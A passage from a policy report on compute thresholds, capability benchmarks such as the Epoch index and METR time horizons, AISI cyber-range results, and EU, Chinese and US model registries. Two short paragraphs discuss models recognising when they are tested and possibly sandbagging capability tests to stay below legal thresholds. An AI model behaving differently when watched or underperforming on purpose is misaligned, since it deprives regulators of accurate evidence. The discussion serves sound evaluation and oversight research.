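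*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds in the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 do not cover compute used at inference. It gives a hypothetical example in which a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts.

Adding the compute used for each answer to the training total wouldn't close the gap. A model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 100,000 tokens to solve a problem uses about 2×10^16 FLOP, or one 500-millionth of the EU threshold. Heim and co-authors leave such compute out of developers' totals because it depends on how others use the model.

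Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their regressions because they had no data on the compute used for answering. Their main results therefore apply only to non-reasoning models, which led the field until reasoning models overtook them.

### Newer models that used less training compute

The best-known case is GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, a capability score of 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. By their formula, a gap that size would otherwise take about 28 times as much compute.

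Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on reasoning training for a smaller model because scaling up the new methods on a larger one would have taken too long. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, and that appears to have been right, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest training compute estimate in its data. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so the comparison between them depends on outside estimates.

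Two older models provide firmer evidence because their developers disclosed the number of active parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI puts training compute at 2.6×10^24 FLOP for DBRX, which Databricks released in March 2024, and 1.0×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, released six weeks later. Despite using less compute, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 30% for DBRX. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although this is only one test.

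### Effective compute

Some researchers adjust for better methods by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor is how many times as much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods of a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5×10^24 FLOP two years after that date. If methods improve sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, its effective compute is

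(5 × 10^24) × 6² = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The model is below the EU's threshold in ordinary FLOP, but its effective compute is above California's threshold of 10^26. With a yearly factor of 3, its effective compute would be 4.5×10^25, which is below California's threshold. Whether the model crosses that threshold therefore depends on which published yearly factor the regulator adopts.

The efficiency factor also varies by task. Mertens and colleagues found a gain of 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro and 11 times on MATH Level 5 over the same period. The factor depends on the reference architecture too. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues found that it grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary dense transformers.

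A larger problem is that nobody can measure a model's efficiency factor until the model has been tested, and by then a regulator could use the test results directly. An average rate is a poor guide to a particular model, and predictions from smaller runs would be unreliable if the gains depend on scale. Effective compute is useful for studying trends, but as a legal unit it would lose the main advantage of FLOP, which is that a developer can calculate the total in advance.

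### What the correlations mean for a model near a threshold

Training compute can correlate strongly with capability across a millionfold range of compute and still be little help in comparing two models that differ by a factor of two. Doubling a model's compute from 7×10^24 to 1.4×10^25 FLOP takes it across the EU threshold. By Denain's trend, the doubling should add about 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but that gain is no larger than the standard error of some scores on the test, such as the 3.7 points for Llama 3 70B.

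Differences between models are larger still. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as models at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. If the spread is symmetrical, each group differs from the median by a factor of about 6.4. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like a typical model from the same developer and period trained with between 1.6×10^24 and 6.4×10^25 FLOP, and one model in five would fall outside that range. Some of the spread probably comes from errors in the compute figures, but the figures a regulator uses also contain errors.

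Crossing a compute threshold can therefore justify a presumption about capability, and the AI Act uses it only for that. Training compute can't establish that a particular model has a dangerous ability, or that a model slightly below the threshold lacks one.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker makes the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Heim and co-authors, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that the thresholds lack a clear scientific basis. A focus on training compute also leaves out data quality and better methods, and a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. According to Ansari, Hooker also considers the link between compute and risk unstable, because risk depends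 on how people use a model.

Heim and co-authors accept much of this. They describe the relationship between capability and systemic risk as poorly understood, and Heim and Koessler's earlier work treats compute as a first filter. They still defend the threshold, arguing that a regulator needs some way to choose which models to examine and that new capabilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs. They want the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year. The Commission would use its power of designation for dangerous smaller models.

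The seriousness of Hooker's objections depends partly on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to find the leading models of the day can rise as training runs grow, but one meant to stop anyone from building a model with a specific dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes this point about international restraints on AI, and warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Algorithmic progress is therefore a much bigger problem for a treaty that prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP than for the EU's filter.

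Compute may now miss leading models even when used only as a filter. Heim and co-authors recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 captures too many older and less risky models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch's index of general capability in September, just behind GPT-6 Astra at 166. If Fable 5.1 was among the Claude models that McCandlish says took less than 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold would have exempted one of the two most capable models on that index from automatic scrutiny. This favours keeping the threshold at 10^25 for now and using capability tests to narrow down the models it captures.

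## Measuring capability on a common baseline

A regulator that uses compute to choose which models to examine still needs a way to examine them, and capability tests are the obvious choice. A score of 70% means little by itself because it depends on how hard the questions were, what tools the model had and how many attempts it made. Before a law can rely on scores, evaluators have to make sure they are comparable across models and years.

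### Three kinds of baseline

A capability baseline is a fixed reference for interpreting a score. It can be a group of people who do the same tasks, an earlier model, or a test whose questions never change.

Human baselines are the easiest to explain to lawmakers. To keep one comparable over several years, evaluators have to recruit people with similar skills each time and give them the same instructions, pay and time limit. They also have to control participants' use of AI, since a programmer with an AI assistant in 2026 sets a much higher baseline than one without an assistant in 2023.

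A reference model has to stay the same, so a rule should name a dated version, because one product name can cover several versions. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126 and the June version at 122, though the uncertainty ranges overlap and the difference may not be real. Someone also has to keep the named version running after its developer withdraws it. This is easier with an open-weight model, because a regulator can store its own copy.

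A fixed test is easy to reuse, but it works only while its questions stay out of training data, its answer key is right and some questions remain hard. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. A baseline meant to last longer has to connect old tests to new ones.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

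The index connects tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, compare it to chess ratings: each model has a single number for its capability, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty. A benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

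A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI gives an example with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the expected scores are

WeirdML: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59%

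ARC-AGI: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Epoch AI calculates the index by working backwards from scores to capability. Suppose a new model scores 59% on WeirdML, which implies a capability of 150, and 48% on ARC-AGI, which implies 145. If the two tests are equally noisy, the best estimate is about 145.6. The ARC-AGI result gets roughly seven times as much weight because its scores rise more steeply with capability. In the middle of the range, an error of ten percentage points in the score shifts the capability estimate by about two points on ARC-AGI but five on WeirdML. ARC-AGI barely distinguishes between very strong models, since models at 170 and 174 would both score above 99%.

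Epoch AI uses scores on 41 benchmarks to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the index combines two reference models with a set of mostly frozen tests.

The method assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. This assumption is convenient but hard to check, because most benchmarks have too few results near the top and bottom to distinguish this curve from similar ones.

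### What the latest scores show

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. The trend line for that week is at about 168, with a 90% prediction range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range.

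Part of that lead may come from changes in the index. Epoch AI fitted the trend to data from 1 September. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, and by November its score was 169. New results change the estimates for all models, and Epoch AI warns that a score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. If the same revision also raised the score of Fable 5.2 by three points, Fable's real lead over the trend was about half as large.

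A law that referred to the index would therefore have to specify which edition it meant and deal with uncertainty in the scores. For example, a rule might cover every model at least as capable as GPT-5, which scores exactly 150 by definition. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.97, with a 90% range from 148.0 to 152.7, so the index can't show whether the rule would cover it.

### METR's time horizon

An index score has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

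METR first timed people on a set of software and research tasks, and paid them extra for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needed two hours and another needed eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. METR then gave the same tasks to models and fitted a curve much like Epoch AI's, with task length in place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

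A model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has about a 77% chance of completing a three-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. Its chance of completing a 48-hour task, two doublings longer, is about 23%. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 2.4 hours, so a rule based on time horizons has to state the success rate as well as the length.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two people give up on a task and a third finishes it in four hours, METR counts it as a four-hour task, although most people with the relevant skills couldn't do it in that time.

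In METR's original results, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it doubled roughly every seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates from METR's results that the horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is close to the rate implied by the Epoch index. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

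The estimates for individual models are much less certain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. At the recent rate of progress, horizons take about 17 months to grow from 6 to 98 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR later corrected the central estimate to about 12 hours. It also reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to the longest METR's tasks can measure.

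The intervals are so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. METR (2026) acknowledges in a progress report that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 added more tasks, but METR (2026) says it still has relatively few that are too hard for the latest models, and that the change in tasks slightly altered the quantity it is estimating. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

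Incomplete coverage is another limitation for a regulator. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to test every release and may skip some.

Time horizons also depend on the field. AISI uses the same approach for cybersecurity tasks, with an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

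### What has to stay the same between tests

An AISI result from December 2026 shows how much information a score needs to have attached. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, it reports that both models took over a well-secured company network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. The main conditions were:

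| Condition | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Network | Hardened, with no deliberate weakness for the model to find |
| Starting access | More than AISI intended, because of a setup error |
| Active defenders | None |
| The model's safeguards | Off |
| Human help | None |
| Median cost | $168 |

The test conditions and the cost of the attack both affect what the result means. Defenders might have stopped the attack, and with its safeguards on, the model might have refused to carry it out. The extra access may have made the task easier. Far more people can afford an attack that costs $168 than one that costs $100,000.

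A complete record also needs the number of runs. If a model succeeds in three runs out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten successes in ten runs, the lower limit is 74%.

AISI's earlier tests show that a small number of runs can mislead. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. Results also depend on how success is counted. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so the same model could be reported as having "solved the range" or as having a 30% success rate.

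Tools can change a score even more than luck can. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio points out that OpenAI's chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Testing a model with the tools its users have is reasonable, but the comparison then covers the tools as well as the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, names the tool with each score in its coding index. GPT-6 Astra scored 62 in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 62 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

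Most new models also let the user choose how much effort they put into an answer, and more effort costs more. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on another Artificial Analysis index but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

Evaluators often limit tokens instead of money, and the choice can greatly change how models compare. The Decoder reports that an AISI range test with a limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times. A spending limit is therefore closer to what matters for misuse, although a token limit is better for comparing how well models use the same amount of text.

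Safeguards create a different problem, because a refusal can be scored as a wrong answer. When safety filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering, evaluators could count the task as a failure or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Suppose Fable 5 would have solved 80% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 50%. Counting the refusals as failures would lower the total score by 6.4 percentage points, while using Opus 4.8's answers would lower it by 2.4.

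A company can also sell one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable having stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A capability threshold should apply to the model without safeguards, since an attacker may bypass them or steal the model. OpenAI took this approach when it tested GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards its customers encounter to measure its ability to exploit software flaws.

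Public bodies have started to standardise some of these choices. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, all tested Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Joint tests are probably the best way to find out which conditions a standard has to fix, because people writing a procedure can leave out choices they don't notice they are making.

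### How tests and baselines lose their value

A test can stop measuring what it used to, even when it is run under identical conditions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real projects, and for a time AI developers routinely quoted their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so no simple adjustment corrects for both.

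Replacing the questions solves the first problem. OpenAI feared that GPT-6 Astra had learned about old software flaws in training, so it built a new version of one cyber test using flaws dating from June to August 2026. But scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, so evaluators have to run some of the same models on both to find out how much harder the new questions are. The Epoch index relies on the same kind of overlap.

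Human baselines have often been poor. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) reviewed 115 of them and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models. A claim that a model is "better than experts" may therefore rest on a few people who had little time or reason to try hard.

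Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models. A model that recognises a test might behave better in a safety test than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse in a capability test and so stay below a legal threshold. Signs of recognition don't prove that a model did either, but they make a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability.

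### The proposed EU test for high-impact capabilities

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This baseline moves as models improve, and the Act provides no test for it. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests one.

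One proposal would combine six benchmarks into a weighted score and compare it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, HumanEval (short programming problems), and small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench (machine-learning projects). The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

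As a demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four tests on 33 models. The resulting formula multiplies each score, expressed from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

They used GPT-4o as the reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99. They chose it only as an illustration and say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

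With that threshold, the capability test and the compute threshold disagree about several well-known models:

| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10^25? | Capability score | Above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3.7×10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

A capability test should provide this sort of correction, since Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but did worse on all four tests. However, results near the threshold are sensitive to small changes in test scores. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have put it level with GPT-4o.

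To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would exempt models that score below 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH Level 5. It isn't clear whether a model must score below both thresholds or only one. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% and 45.2%, so it would be exempt only if one is enough. The percentages are only examples, but a final rule would have to specify whether both are required.

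DeepSeek-R1 shows a more serious weakness of testing in stages. It scored only 49.9% on MMLU-Pro because it kept running out of tokens before answering, so the first stage would have exempted it, even though it is well above both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o on the Epoch index. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the error and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. Their data also implausibly gives Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, 73.3% on MATH Level 5, slightly more than o1-preview. This may be because the study filled some gaps in the data with statistical estimates. The formula's weights depend partly on such entries.

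The overall ranking seems fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four benchmarks, the order changed for only about 3% to 4% of model pairs. That is reassuring for the general method, but a legal threshold depends on the few models close to it.

The proposal also specifies many test conditions that other evaluations leave open. Models answer without worked examples but may reason step by step, and most question-and-answer results are averages of three runs. For longer tasks, the model gets a command line, Python and a file editor. The regulator would review the tests, the threshold and the procedures every six months. It would drop a benchmark once the top three models were within one percentage point of the maximum score.

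Two of the criteria for choosing benchmarks have become outdated. The questions should be public so that companies can test their own models, but public questions are also the most likely to end up in training data. SWE-bench Verified was in the proposed basket, and OpenAI declared it unreliable within months of the study's publication. Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for hidden test sets, which now look necessary. They also suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run. At the $26.54 per task that O'Shei reports for Fable 5.2, this budget would cover only 37 tasks, fewer than the 50 in the proposed subset of SWE-bench Verified.

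A company might also try to keep its score low. To counter this, the study relies partly on reputation, because customers would see the weak result too, and partly on a rule that the regulator's score takes precedence if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the same method. It also suggests statistical checks and whistleblower reports. These measures are aimed at developers who deliberately lower their scores. They may not work if the model itself recognises the test and underperforms, because the regulator could get the same low score and employees would have nothing to report.

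### One index or separate scores

A single index is attractive because models' abilities tend to rise together. In the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the main component accounted for 69% of the variation in scores and the next for 18%. A single number is also simple to write into law, and averaging over many tests reduces the effect of a bad test.

But a regulator may care about the remaining variation. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general Epoch index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite weak results in software engineering.

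Comparisons with people are harder still. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both results, so calling a model "above human level" on a general index has no clear meaning. A high general score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

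The strongest case for separate scores comes from cybersecurity. On the general index, GPT-6 Astra was only four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, or three to four months of progress at the usual rate. Yet it always succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy network, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that success on the company's easiest group of real-world hacking challenges rose from 14% to 63%. A regulator watching only the general index could easily have missed this change. A specialised model might escape attention entirely, since Epoch AI says that such models can get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field.

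Even a good score for one field has to match the harm a rule is meant to prevent. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Neither model that Irregular compared solved any of its hardest challenges, but AISI considers its own results evidence that GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level. The two evaluators used different tasks, so both results can be right, but a regulator who saw only one would have incomplete information.

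The approaches can be combined. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which addresses whether a model counts as general-purpose under the AI Act, scores four areas of cognitive ability separately and then merges the scores into one measure of generality. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. A general index seems good enough to decide which models to examine first, but decisions about a specific danger should depend on tests of that danger.

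Separate thresholds produce more false alarms. If a regulator sets thresholds in five fields and each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, about 23% of harmless models will cross at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Scores for a single field also tend to be noisier because they draw on fewer benchmarks. Retesting flagged models would remove many of these errors, and each run costs a few hundred dollars, far less than training the model.

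## Recording compute and capability in a model registry

A model registry is a collection of structured records about AI models, kept by a public authority. For compute totals and test scores to be comparable across companies and years, each record has to include both and explain how they were obtained. No government appears to run a registry like this. The EU comes closest, because providers of the largest models already have to supply most of this information, but in separate documents for different readers.

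### What the EU already collects

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and include the "information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces this text along with recital 112, which supports early notification on the grounds that safety measures are harder to apply after a developer has released an open model.

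Providers submit notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they also use it to submit incident reports and Model Reports. In Model Reports, companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice describe a model's risks and the tests they ran. The AI Office therefore receives the compute figure in one document and the capability results in another.

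The Act also requires technical documentation of the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use. For models with systemic risk, the documentation also includes test results. The provider keeps it up to date but hands it over only when the AI Office asks. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, gives the example of a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model.

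Providers have to write a separate version of the documentation for companies that build on their models. According to the European Commission, this version covers the architecture, the parameters and the origin of the training data, but not the training compute. A company that modifies the model needs the original compute to apply the one-third rule. If this version included that figure, the company would not have to use the fallback limit.

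Open-source models are another gap. Providers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities unless the model carries systemic risk. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal how many tokens the model processed in training, so there may be no official compute record for an open model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. These are also the models that other companies can modify most easily.

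Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler. A provider that gives incorrect or incomplete answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

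The European Commission can also gather its own evidence on capability. Under a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Cornelißen reports that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

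### The missing public list

Nearly everything described so far is confidential. The main exception is the list of models with systemic risk, which Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, publication must respect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the list should contain apart from the models.

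The Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its guidelines page for providers explains how to notify a model but doesn't link to a list of notified models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued just before enforcement began, doesn't mention such a list either, though it announces a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. In September the Commission would not comment on which versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

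A list could still exist on an obscure page, but it does little good if the public can't find it. The trade-secret proviso may justify leaving out details, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding the names of models that companies advertise and sell.

Some names may be legitimately missing, because providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even a "new" release in late 2026 might fall under this transitional period, because the European Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. The Commission acknowledges that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that aren't public. A list of product names would therefore be misleading unless it also showed which products share a pre-training run.

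The Act requires summaries of training data to be published, but there is no official list of the models that need one. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had to work out which models should have had a summary. By 7 August 2026, it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing, as it reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). With an official list, anyone could have checked which summaries were missing.

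### Annex XIII puts compute beside benchmarks

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider before designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training dataset
- the training compute, in FLOP or estimated from cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
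- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex is the closest current law comes to a combined record of compute and capability, but it includes no benchmarks, test conditions, passing scores or weights for the criteria. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for an "overall assessment", which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. The Commission can make the criteria more specific through a delegated act.

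The procedure for designation would work better with a standing record, because the AI Office has little time to find out how a provider counted its compute and whether two test results are comparable. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to a model if a majority of its members agree. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

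Providers would also benefit from a dated record of the scores and reference models the Commission used to designate a model. They can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but they must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", and without that record they cannot show that something has changed.

### Filings in China and the American states

China has two filing systems, and neither depends on training compute. Since 2022, companies offering recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion have had to file basic information and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI services with the same potential influence have also had to pass a security assessment and register. The regulator publishes the names of registered algorithms and services but not the full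 filings.

The Chinese assessment includes a numerical test. The technical requirements behind it call for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The test measures whether the model avoids prohibited content, not its capability, so a weak model that reliably refuses prohibited requests could pass more easily than a strong one.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law depends on a compute threshold, but a developer doesn't have to report how much compute it used to train a model. New York's RAISE Act will require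 developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Record | Training compute | Capability results | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Yes | Only if the provider contests the classification | AI Office |
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Yes, for systemic-risk models | AI Office on request; national authorities through it |
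| EU Model Report | Not its main purpose | Yes | AI Office |
| EU list under Article 52(6) | Not required | Not required | Public, once it exists |
| Chinese filings | No | Tests for prohibited content | Regulator; the public sees names and basic details |
| California transparency report | Not required | Summaries of risk assessments, for large developers | Public |

### Proposals for a fuller registry

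Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models in 2023, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Developers would disclose information about their models to the government, which could see what companies were building before deciding how to regulate it. Registration would be a lighter requirement than a licence, because the government wouldn't have to approve each model.

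*AI Model Registries* (2024), by the research organisation Convergence Analysis with Hadfield as a co-author, develops the idea in more detail. The proposed registry would record a model's architecture and size, the compute and data used in training, and evaluation results. Its design is based partly on registries in other high-impact industries.

That proposal would be enforced mainly by allowing other businesses to use only registered models, so a developer that failed to register would lose its customers. Legal action against the developer would be a second resort. The EU instead puts the whole burden on the provider, and the Commission's FAQ says that an employer who gives staff access to a model needn't verify the model's compliance.

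Enforcement through customers is attractive because the state doesn't have to find every unregistered model itself. It would only work if the register were public, since customers can't check a confidential one. It would also be weak against a developer that uses its best model only internally and has no customers to lose.

### Formats that already exist

A registry needs a format that software can read, so that officials don't have to compare PDFs by hand. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, already has parts of such a format. Developers can add structured data to record a model's parent and whether the new model is a fine-tuned, merged or quantised version (one that stores the parameters with fewer bits). They can also add benchmark results. Developers fill in these fields themselves, and many leave them blank.

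Inspect, the open-source testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, records test conditions more thoroughly. It automatically saves a log of each evaluation, including the model, task, settings, tokens used and every answer. A short registry entry could link to this log so that a regulator who doubted a score could check the answers behind it.

Neither format was designed to record training compute by phase or by counting rule. Combining them with a compute record mostly requires agreeing on the fields.

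### A sample entry

The model in the following example entry, Example-1, and all its results are invented. Its compute figures are those of the hypothetical model used earlier to compare counting rules, now split by number format.

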